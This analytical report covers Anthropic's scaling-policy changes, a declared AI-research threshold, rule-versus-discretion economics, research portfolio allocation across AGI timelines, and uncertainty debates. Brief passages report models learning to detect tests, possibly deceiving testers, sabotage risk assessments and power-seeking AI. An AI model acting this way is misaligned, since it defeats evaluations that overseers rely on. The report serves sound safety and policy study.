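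The third reason was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very burdensome safeguards or to pause. The stricter the promised response, the stronger the temptation to interpret the evidence conveniently. But this problem arises mainly because the company judges its own models, and an independent judge would have less reason to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed.

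Finally, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

### Assessments of the change

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments that the company thought the danger was serious. A report in which the company calls the risk too high and then defends the release will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent.

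They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise by pausing, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise by using the escape clause, but that would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They think the third option, saying openly that it would not keep the promise, was the best. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they also think it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals, and that it should push harder for regulation if competition is really the obstacle.

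Mowshowitz is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, he thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on those promises and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, he calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding.

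The two assessments disagree less about the facts than about the purpose of a promise. Version 3.0 is an improvement if a promise is meant to describe accurately what a company will do, but it gives up a good deal if a promise is meant to make the company do something it would otherwise avoid.

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delay if it has a model that can dramatically accelerate research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic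 risks. The leading American companies are only months apart, so the condition about competitors may never be met.

The policy's threshold for automated AI research is now met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, or expects them to, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be a factor of 9, and doubling the rate would raise it to 9 × 9 = 81. The second condition is harder to meet than a doubling of researchers' productivity, because doubling their productivity need not double the rate of progress.

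In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw an unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

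On November 10, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner sees a good reason to allow this. The research that speeds up progress is already finished by the time test results show the speedup, so a company that waits for those results will always decide late. Anthropic had acknowledged this problem eight days earlier, when it said it had noticed a previous significant acceleration only afterwards.

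But outsiders can't check unpublished expectations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and an outside review of its reports on this work, but it does not require a pause. Anthropic declared the threshold met early, once doing so had fairly light consequences, which is some evidence for the argument about incentives. However, a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things. Either way, a trigger that a company declares readily because it has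 few consequences gives less protection than the 2023 policy seemed to offer.

Anthropic has since shown some caution that no rule required. Besides adopting the 14-day wait, it said it would extend the delay to its next model if its safety work was not good enough by January, The Straits Times reports. Outsiders don't know what "good enough" means, so they can't tell whether the company has met its own standard.

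### What discretion loses and what a rule costs

In the 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a sensible decision-maker can do worse by staying free to choose. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it won't pay for dams and levees there. But if people build anyway, the government's best remaining choice is to protect them, and people build because they expect this.

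The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a government threatens to suspend any model whose developer has neglected safety. A careful developer's model is worth 100 to the country. A careless developer's model is worth 50 if the government allows it and 40 if the government suspends it. A government with discretion will allow the careless model, because 50 is more than 40. The developer knows this and neglects safety to save money, so the country gets 50. If the law made suspension automatic, the developer would invest in safety, the country would get 100, and the government would not have to suspend anything.

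A rigid rule does the most harm when something happens that nobody foresaw. Suppose there is a probability s that the country urgently needs the new model, perhaps to repel a cyberattack, when a false alarm has suspended it, and that obeying the rule would then result in a loss of 200. The rule's expected value is 100(1 − s) − 200s = 100 − 300s. If discretion still yields 50 in every case, it is better than the rule when s is above about 17%.

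This analysis fits a government better than a company in a race. A law can make every developer careful, but Anthropic is right that its own promise to pause doesn't make competitors careful and may help them catch up. The people most likely to change their behaviour because of the promise were Anthropic's own employees, who had to finish the safeguards, and legislators looking for a model to copy. Discretion over whether to pause weakens the promise's effect on both groups.

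Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having new economic rules take effect only after two years. Two years would be far too long for AI, but Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Ninety days' notice would give critics time to object while leaving the company free to correct mistakes.

Precise triggers have drawbacks. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger that is too insensitive lets harm build up unnoticed. Keeping indicators current takes money and skilled staff, and without these resources monitoring becomes occasional. Vague triggers can be worse. In experiments based on climate change, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much was enough,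 even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

Some public rules set a procedure without dictating the response. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must report a potential international health emergency to the World Health Organization within a set time. The report ensures that other governments know, but it does not by itself close any borders. An AI law could similarly require a developer to tell a public agency within days that it had met a threshold. The agency would then have a month to publish its decision and reasons, even if it chose to do nothing.

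### Rehearsing the response

Even a well-written trigger is useless if the people responsible can't take the action it is meant to set off. RAND's "Day After" games on AGI, mentioned earlier, let people try responding to a crisis. Players discuss what the crisis means and recommend what to do. Shenk and colleagues draw on 26 economic games held between April 2025 and May 2026. These typically had 10 to 16 players, including former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts. Another RAND report covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, with five scenarios that include a cyberattack and an energy crisis in Europe. Some games may appear in both reports.

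In nearly every economic game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. They also noted that the US government relies on taxing wages, so its revenue would fall just as more people needed help. This is a problem for the job-loss trigger, which depends on the Treasury being able to pay. Recommendations from these games include real-time monitoring of the labour market, government experts who can evaluate AI without relying on the companies, and prepared plans for dealing with very powerful AI firms.

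*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game about a security crisis. In the game, intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it believes represents AGI, and asks for government support. Players had to judge whether these claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to do so quickly. Anthropic's announcement in November raised a similar difficulty, though the company did not claim to have AGI.

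Players had the same facts in the game but still disagreed, and their advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

These findings are the players' judgements, not predictions of what AGI will do. The designers choose the crisis, so a game in which AI destroys jobs quickly can't show that AI will do so. Players may agree because of the scenario or because they have similar backgrounds. Nobody can check their advice against what would have happened. For the economic games, RAND also used an AI tool to combine the notes before researchers reviewed the result. The games are more reliable as evidence of what institutions lack today. If former officials can't say who has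 the authority to verify a company's claim about AGI, a trigger that depends on such a claim needs an official named to verify it before its threshold is made more precise.

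## Dividing research effort among the possible outcomes

Several of the measures discussed so far depend on knowledge that nobody has yet, such as how to catch dangerous faults during a waiting period or how to tell whether a company has met a trigger. Research could supply some of this knowledge. But a project that would be valuable if AGI is ten years away may be worthless if AGI arrives next year, so governments, foundations and companies have to decide how much research to aim at each outcome.

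### Probability times leverage

The value of more work aimed at an outcome is the outcome's probability multiplied by the work's leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if that outcome occurs. If every extra researcher were as useful as the last, all effort should go to the outcome where this value is highest. In practice returns diminish, because the first people to work on a problem usually take the most promising ideas.

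Owen Cotton-Barratt argued, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that the expected benefits of research often grow with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. One reason is that people seldom know how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten. If a solution is as likely to take 10 to 100 years of work as 100 to 1,000, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same chance of success. Doubling from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as doubling from 100 to 200.

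Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, Lᵢ the leverage of work on it and xᵢ its share of the effort. The aim is to maximise

Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ × ln(xᵢ),

with shares that add up to 1. A little more work on outcome i adds benefit at the rate pᵢLᵢ/xᵢ. In the best split this rate is the same for every outcome, since otherwise moving some effort from one to another would help. Therefore

xᵢ = pᵢLᵢ / Σ pⱼLⱼ,

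and each outcome gets effort in proportion to its weight.

Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving soon and a 70% chance of arriving later, and work aimed at early arrival has twice the leverage of work aimed at later arrival. Multiplying probability by leverage gives a weight of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for early arrival and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for later arrival. Early arrival should then get 0.6/1.3, or about 46% of the effort, and later arrival about 54%.

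The blog post *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* uses a different assumption, that benefits grow with the square root of effort, so that four times the work does twice the good. The best shares are then proportional to the squares of the weights. Here is the share for early arrival under each assumption:

| Leverage of early work, relative to later work | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | No diminishing returns |
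|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| Equal | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| Double | 46% | 42% | 0% |
| Triple | 56% | 62% | 100% |
| Five times | 68% | 82% | 100% |

If returns are logarithmic, doubling the leverage changes the split exactly as much as doubling the odds of early arrival. A funder who studies forecasts closely but guesses at leverage can therefore misjudge the split as badly as one who guesses at the forecasts.

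Moderate errors in dividing the money do little harm. A funder who ignored leverage and gave early arrival 30% instead of the optimal 46% would do as well as one who split the money optimally but had about 6% less of it. Giving early arrival only 5% would be like losing about half the money.

The formula is unreliable for very small shares. It implies that ignoring any possible outcome is infinitely bad, which can't be right, and it doesn't account for problems that need a minimum team size before anyone makes progress. The formula also describes the whole field's combined effort, so one researcher's best choice depends on what others are already working on. If 70 of a field's 100 researchers already work on early arrival, the next researcher would do about 2.7 times as much good by working on later arrival, even though the ideal split is nearly equal.

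### Planning for a wide range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates rather than choose short or long timelines, because well-informed people disagree and nobody has good grounds for dismissing the others. Many of those people are also very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AI to surpass experts soon, but his probabilities imply a 28% chance that it happens during the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

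Ord's own forecast is for "transformative AI", a higher bar than AGI. Such AI could take over the world if it were misaligned and would double the speed of scientific progress. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

He warns politicians not to use this uncertainty as an excuse to assume whatever date for transformative AI is convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree won't work either, since they may still disagree when it arrives.

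Ord thinks work should focus somewhat more on early arrival than the probabilities alone suggest, because society would be least prepared then. In the formula, this means giving work on early arrival higher leverage. He wants governments and universities to focus more on early arrival, but suspects that people who already specialise in AI safety may focus on it too much.

If AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035, export controls may have led China to build its own strong chip industry, today's leading companies may have failed, and job losses may have made voters much more supportive of regulation. Ord concludes that people should put less effort into plans that depend on who is in charge now and be more open to plans that couldn't work today.

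They would also have time for work that matures slowly, such as founding an organisation or training students. When Allan Dafoe told Ord about "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field. Ord also helped start Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined since 2009. Most new organisations never grow like that, however.

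Ord gives the example of a book, which he estimates takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. If a project has a probability q of finishing too late, it is worth choosing over a quick project only if it would do at least 1/(1 − q) times as much good when finished in time. That is 1.25 times as much when q is 20% and twice as much when q is 50%.

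The 80% is slightly too high, because a book published just before transformative AI has hardly any time to influence anyone. It also depends on Ord's dates. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, so on his forecast a five-year project begun in 2026 would probably finish too late. Ord adds that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable and can matter more than the risk of being late. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for these factors.

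### Whether early arrival gives higher leverage

The usual argument that preparing for early AGI has extra leverage is that few people are doing it and the danger of losing control would be greater. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) accepts both points but finds strong considerations on the other side. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research, a narrower milestone than AGI: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

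Forethought distinguishes between reducing the risk that AI takes power from people and improving the future if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI. The value of reducing takeover risk is the reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The value of improving that future is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. In both cases, the value depends partly on whether other people solve other problems. Preventing a takeover achieves much less if a handful of people then use AI to rule everyone else.

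Two of Forethought's researchers separately estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. For each date, they guessed the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as war, leaving enough people with good values in positions of influence, and avoiding serious mistakes about what to value. They then multiplied the four numbers:

| AI research fully automated by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
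|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The second researcher's numbers are much lower, mainly because of a far more pessimistic guess about people's values. But the split of research effort depends only on how the dates compare, and both researchers rate the 2035 future highest, 30–50% above the one for 2027 and 55–90% above the one for 2045. (The first researcher's four guesses for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which would lower the 90% to about 75%.) A very early date does worse mainly because a small group might seize power during a sudden change, and a late one because the researchers expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence.

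This reduces the advantage of early work. Suppose early work would cut the risk of a takeover by twice as much as later work, but preventing a takeover later is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much. Early work then has only 1.3 to 1.5 times the leverage of later work. In the example with a 30% chance of early arrival, the share for early work falls from 46% to between 36% and 40%.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should still focus on early dates. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. For work on improving the future, Forethought tentatively favours dates more than ten years away.

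Forethought describes the note as rough and does not estimate how likely each date is. The researchers call many of their numbers guesses, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They are more confident in the general point that the calculation should include the value of the future. The low score for 2045 also depends on a value judgement. One researcher put China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage at 10% for the first date and 50% for the last, and a Chinese planner would presumably not count that increase as a loss.

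Part of the advice to funders may already be out of date. Forethought expects money to buy more on longer timelines, because funders will be able to pay for AI systems to do research, but this has already begun. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude now writes almost all the code for alignment research there. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

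### Anthropic's portfolio of 2023

Effort can also follow the difficulty of alignment instead of the date. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was an early plan of this kind. The company thought that making advanced AI safe could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible, and it planned for three cases:

| Case | What would be true | What Anthropic would do | Research that matters most |
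|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help governments with problems such as automation | Better training methods |
| Intermediate | Disaster is plausible, but focused work can prevent it | Identify the dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train AI | Better training methods, and research that finds their faults |
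| Pessimistic | Nobody can control an AI much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and urge the world to stop | Research on whether models are really safe |

Existing methods included training a model on people's ratings of its answers and to follow a written set of principles. Research on whether models are really safe included interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world would halt AI progress while researchers kept working on safety.

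The company expected its safety research to have the most leverage in the intermediate case. If the three cases were equally likely and a unit of safety research did four times as much good in the intermediate case as in either of the others, the formula would give that case two thirds of the effort and each of the others a sixth.

Anthropic's plan spread its research over the three cases, but the company was building advanced models in all of them. Spreading the research can't offset the risk from that business decision, which does little harm in the optimistic case but could be disastrous in the pessimistic one, where, by Anthropic's own account, nobody should develop very advanced AI. Anthropic answered that some dangers appear only in the largest models, so researchers need such models to study them and to convince others that the danger is real. This is a good reason to have access to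 advanced models, but it doesn't show that one more company had to compete in building them.

### How the portfolio developed

Since 2023, the evidence about present models has mostly favoured the easier cases. Anthropic now uses one AI system to try to provoke another into misbehaving and a third to judge the result. Leike reports that by this measure Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, and that simple changes to training had large effects. He still thinks researchers have been working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models do.

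His colleague Evan Hubinger draws a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of an internal Anthropic document, Hubinger calls most current models pretty well aligned but argues that researchers haven't yet faced the problems that are expected to make alignment hard. They have not had to supervise systems smarter than themselves, and they have done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which would reward a model for gaining money and power.

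Hubinger's estimates show how a research portfolio can change with the evidence. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 5–10% for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and at 20–25% for training on long real-world tasks. He has since lowered the first estimate to 1–5% and still considers the second danger the most worrying. If these were the only two dangers, work on each had equal leverage, and effort were divided in proportion to the midpoints of these ranges, the first danger's share would fall from 25% to about 12%.

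Work on measuring safety has grown a good deal. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed their reasoning. According to Anthropic's safety roadmap, interpretability had become an important part of the company's model assessments by October 2026.

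Anthropic has also begun the work on society that it had planned for the optimistic case. The research agenda for its new institute (Anthropic, 2026) covers how AI will affect jobs, who will adopt it and how society can withstand new threats. But some of the agenda's questions belong to harder cases, such as who could slow AI down if it began improving itself very quickly.

The plan for the pessimistic case has advanced less. Anthropic no longer promises to pause, and it has set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027 to either publish proposals for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it won't. In October it also retired its main alignment goal while it considers which goals would work best. Part of that goal was to check samples of training data for conflicts with the principles Claude is meant to follow, but the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. Dropping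 work that finds nothing new is good portfolio management. But Anthropic's roadmap lists projects without their budgets, so outsiders can't tell how the company divides its effort.

### Research that tells the outcomes apart

Some research is valuable mainly because it shows which outcome is coming. Suppose a team can take on only one of two projects. It can improve today's training methods, or it can prepare for a halt by collecting evidence of danger and finding ways to verify that companies have stopped. With invented scores:

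| Project | Alignment is fairly hard (60% likely) | Alignment is extremely hard (40% likely) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve training methods | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Prepare for a halt | 20 | 80 | 44 |

Without more information, the team should improve training methods, for an expected value of 60. If a study could first show for certain how hard alignment is, the team could always pick the right project, for an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. The study would therefore be worth up to 92 − 60 = 32.

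Real studies make mistakes. If this one gives the right answer with probability q in either case, following it has an expected value of

0.6 × [100q + 20(1 − q)] + 0.4 × 80q = 12 + 80q.

If the study is 80% accurate, the team can expect 76, so the study is worth up to 16, more than a quarter of the 60 the team could expect without it. At 60% accuracy, the study is worth nothing because the team can expect 60 with or without it.

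Accuracy is hard to achieve where it matters most. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that if a model passes even very hard tests, alignment could be easy, or the model could have learned to deceive its testers. Researchers can hardly tell which by watching its behaviour, so the company called interpretability a big and risky bet. The problem has since appeared in a mild form, as some models can tell when someone is testing them. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 better at noticing tests, and that the final model was less aware of tests and better behaved.

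It would also be useful to measure how fast safety research makes AI safer, because this rate had a large effect on the best delay in Bostrom's models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. If safety research is productive, even a strict limit on danger causes little delay. Nobody knows how productive it is, so even a rough measurement would help legislators decide whether a waiting period should last weeks or years.

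### RAND's research agenda

Sarma and colleagues propose a research agenda to improve forecasts of AGI. They want forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, AI tests that researchers continually renew, better models of how AI spreads through the economy, and independent teams to look for flaws in the most influential forecasting models. Better indicators would make surprises less likely and help governments decide when to reconsider a policy, but Sarma and colleagues don't expect the research to produce an exact date for AGI.

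They also admit that their priorities can't all be important at once, because different priorities matter under different assumptions about AI. On the shortest timelines, most wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive before the projects finished. They present the whole list anyway because they think over-preparing would do far less harm here than under-preparing.

This is a reasonable defence of having an agenda, but it leaves open where a funder with a limited budget should start. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to begin with whatever they can do fastest, and that would probably suit a funder too. Researchers can learn something from a forecasting tournament within a year or two. In an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI tests. By the second year the researchers' forecasts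 had improved, while the superforecasters still expected too little progress. A good model of how AI spreads through the economy would need years of data on how firms use it, so funding one is mainly useful if AGI arrives later.

### Specialists in a diversified field

A field can cover several outcomes without each researcher doing so. Diminishing returns apply to a whole field, but a single researcher often gets increasing returns, because expertise takes years to build. People also differ in what they do well. Suppose an experienced official could produce 10 units of urgent policy work or 4 of slow institution-building in a year, while a graduate student could produce 2 or 6. If both split their time evenly, together they produce 6 units of urgent work and 5 of slow work. If each specialises in what they do best, they produce 10 and 6.

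Specialising lets people make bets that would be reckless if the whole field made them. AGI may arrive in the fourth year of a student's six-year doctorate, but that doesn't make the doctorate a bad choice if other people are preparing for AGI to arrive early.

Dividing research effort works only if researchers make different bets. In the first example, later arrival has the larger weight, 0.7 against 0.6. If every researcher chose on that basis, nobody would work on early arrival. Each has to consider what the others are already doing, which is hard to find out. Ord says he isn't sure how the field's effort is divided, and he asks funders and career advisers to think about the shape of the whole portfolio. They can do this more easily than a researcher choosing a project, but if the main funders share one view of the future, the field may still end up making a single bet.

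A reader of *Alignment is not solved* objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the alignment research, they may all make the same subtle mistake and none may notice it. Funding ten lines of research would then give less protection than it appears to. Funders could reduce this risk by having models from different developers, and some people, check the same results.

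## Whether weighing each outcome is too vague to guide action

A funder who spreads research over several outcomes, or a government that prepares for all of them, can seem to be avoiding the question of what will happen. Four objections to the case-by-case stance grow out of this suspicion:

- It predicts nothing, so no event could show that it was wrong.
- It doesn't rank the options.
- It leaves so much to judgement that people with something to gain end up deciding.
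- It can't rally the public or foreign allies as a single clear message can.

A policy can escape one of these objections and still fall to another, so they need separate answers.

### Tyler Cowen's argument for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) uses uncertainty to argue for a definite policy in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, a March 2023 essay on his blog Marginal Revolution. He points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring. It may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion, but he argues that anyone replaying history would still want it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also distrusts long chains of argument about the future. He thinks people become gloomier the longer they argue, because it is easier to describe destruction than to picture how a transformed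 society would hold together.

Cowen then considers the reply that nobody would board a plane without any idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Americans have enjoyed decades of physical safety and fairly slow technological change, and he expects this calm to end whatever anyone does about AI, so he thinks they should at least get something in return. He argues that cheap intelligence would bring immense benefits and could help with other threats to human survival, while waiting might only mean that China shapes the technology. He sees no prospect of an international agreement. He does support alignment work and has funded some.

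### The "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy"

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought this was a plain mistake and gave it a name. As Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes it, someone commits the fallacy by reasoning that a situation is completely uncertain and that it will therefore be fine. Alexander looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and rejected three candidates:

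- **Inventions don't kill everyone.** People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species grew out of an earlier human ancestor, and says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time. That suggests a risk near 100%.
- **Extinction is only one possibility among many.** Suppose a starship 100 miles long approaches the Earth. Its crew might want to trade, to study us, to convert us or to kill us. Thinking up more harmless reasons for the visit doesn't make the deadly one less likely.
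- **Nobody has proved the danger.** Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right that uncertainty alone doesn't favour safety. But his own rule for total ignorance, giving a statement a 50% chance, is no better. A planner who knew nothing could give 50% each to "AI kills everyone", "a few people use AI to rule for good" and "everyone shares the gains", for a total of 150%, although at most one of the three can happen. Alexander makes a more important point when he says that anyone who calls extinction a "distant possibility" is making an estimate and needs to argue for it. He puts the chance at 33%, but he doesn't derive that figure in his post either.

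The post also leaves out Cowen's points about China and the impossibility of standing still. These are the stronger part of his essay because they compare going ahead with the alternatives. But they depend on forecasts about diplomacy and world order, and it is odd for Cowen to treat the harms of waiting as fairly clear when he considers the harms of AI unforeseeable. His question about what the alternative would be remains valid despite Alexander's criticism, but he doesn't give the evidence needed to support his conclusion that we should "take the plunge."

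For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* adds that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, and that the people who predicted it correctly are the ones who worry about controlling AI. Their correct predictions show that agnosticism can be mistaken. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because someone can be right about what AI can do and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of it.

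On the EconTalk podcast, Cowen also asked those worried about AGI for a proper model, according to *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model'*. In a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) published, Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that alignment researchers hadn't tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers. But he doubted that a formal model would help much, and said his own paper aimed only to show that AI seeking power against its makers' wishes is a credible scientific hypothesis. That is enough reason for a planner to consider the outcome, but not enough to determine how much weight to give it.

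### What could show the stance to be wrong

People who take the case-by-case stance commit the fallacy only if they use it as a reason to relax. One mistake listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview, is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. But even a planner who avoids this mistake doesn't predict which outcome will occur, so the first objection still needs an answer.

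A hospital can buy a backup generator without predicting a power cut, and a year without power cuts doesn't show that the purchase was foolish. Events can still show that the hospital was wrong, for example if the generator fails to start, or if a flood closes the wards when the hospital had planned only for power cuts.

An AI policy can fail in the same ways. If officials say they could stop all large training runs within days, a drill can show that it would take them months. If their list of outcomes describes AI in 2030 as no better than in 2025, AI can improve enough to make the list out of date, as happened to the OECD's stall scenario. Officials' ranges can also be too narrow. Suppose they give ranges for 20 quantities, such as next year's spending on AI chips, and say each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value. About 16 of the true values should fall inside their ranges.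 If only nine do, the officials were overconfident.

The stance as a whole would also become a mistake if the evidence for one outcome became overwhelming.

### Elga's two bets

The second objection is about ranking. A planner who can't defend one probability can give a range, such as 10% to 80%. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities and usually represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that this approach is appealing because standard theory seems to attribute more definite attitudes to people than they have reason to hold.

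The Princeton philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person would never use such a range. He first shows why ranges are tempting. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact number seems right for the chance that the next object is toothpaste.

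Elga then offers two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. You know beforehand that both are coming, and you learn nothing about H in between.

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

If p is the probability of H, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and Bet B is worth 25p − 10. Bet A is worth taking when p is below 60%, and Bet B when p is above 40%, so someone with a single probability will always want at least one of them. But if your range is 10% to 80%, Bet A is worth anywhere from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. You could reasonably decline either. If you decline both, though, you get nothing, when accepting both would have earned you a certain $5.

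A legislature could do the same thing. Suppose H is the claim that alignment is hard. One bill speeds up the use of AI in public services, which gains 15 if alignment is easy and loses 10 if it is hard. Another pays for emergency powers over AI companies, which loses 10 if alignment is easy and gains 15 if it is hard. Legislators could reject each bill in turn as too uncertain, and so give up the sure gain of 5 from passing both.

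Elga considers several rules that would let someone keep the range but not decline both bets:

- **Use the midpoint, 45%.** This works, but if the evidence can't justify an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could justify exact betting odds.
- **Narrow the range after each choice.** Someone who declined Bet A would then put H between 60% and 80%, and so accept Bet B. By the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make a person more confident of rain without any news about the weather.
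- **Make a plan, or judge the two choices together.** Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers Bet B, she stands to win or lose the same amounts whether or not she has declined Bet A. He concludes that her earlier choice can't make it irrational to decline Bet B now.

Some philosophers, such as Isaac Levi, have accepted the consequence that a rational person could decline both bets. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this and can only ask readers to imagine such a person vividly. Others dispute Elga's reasoning. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make a reasonable series of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks that Elga doesn't prove his case.

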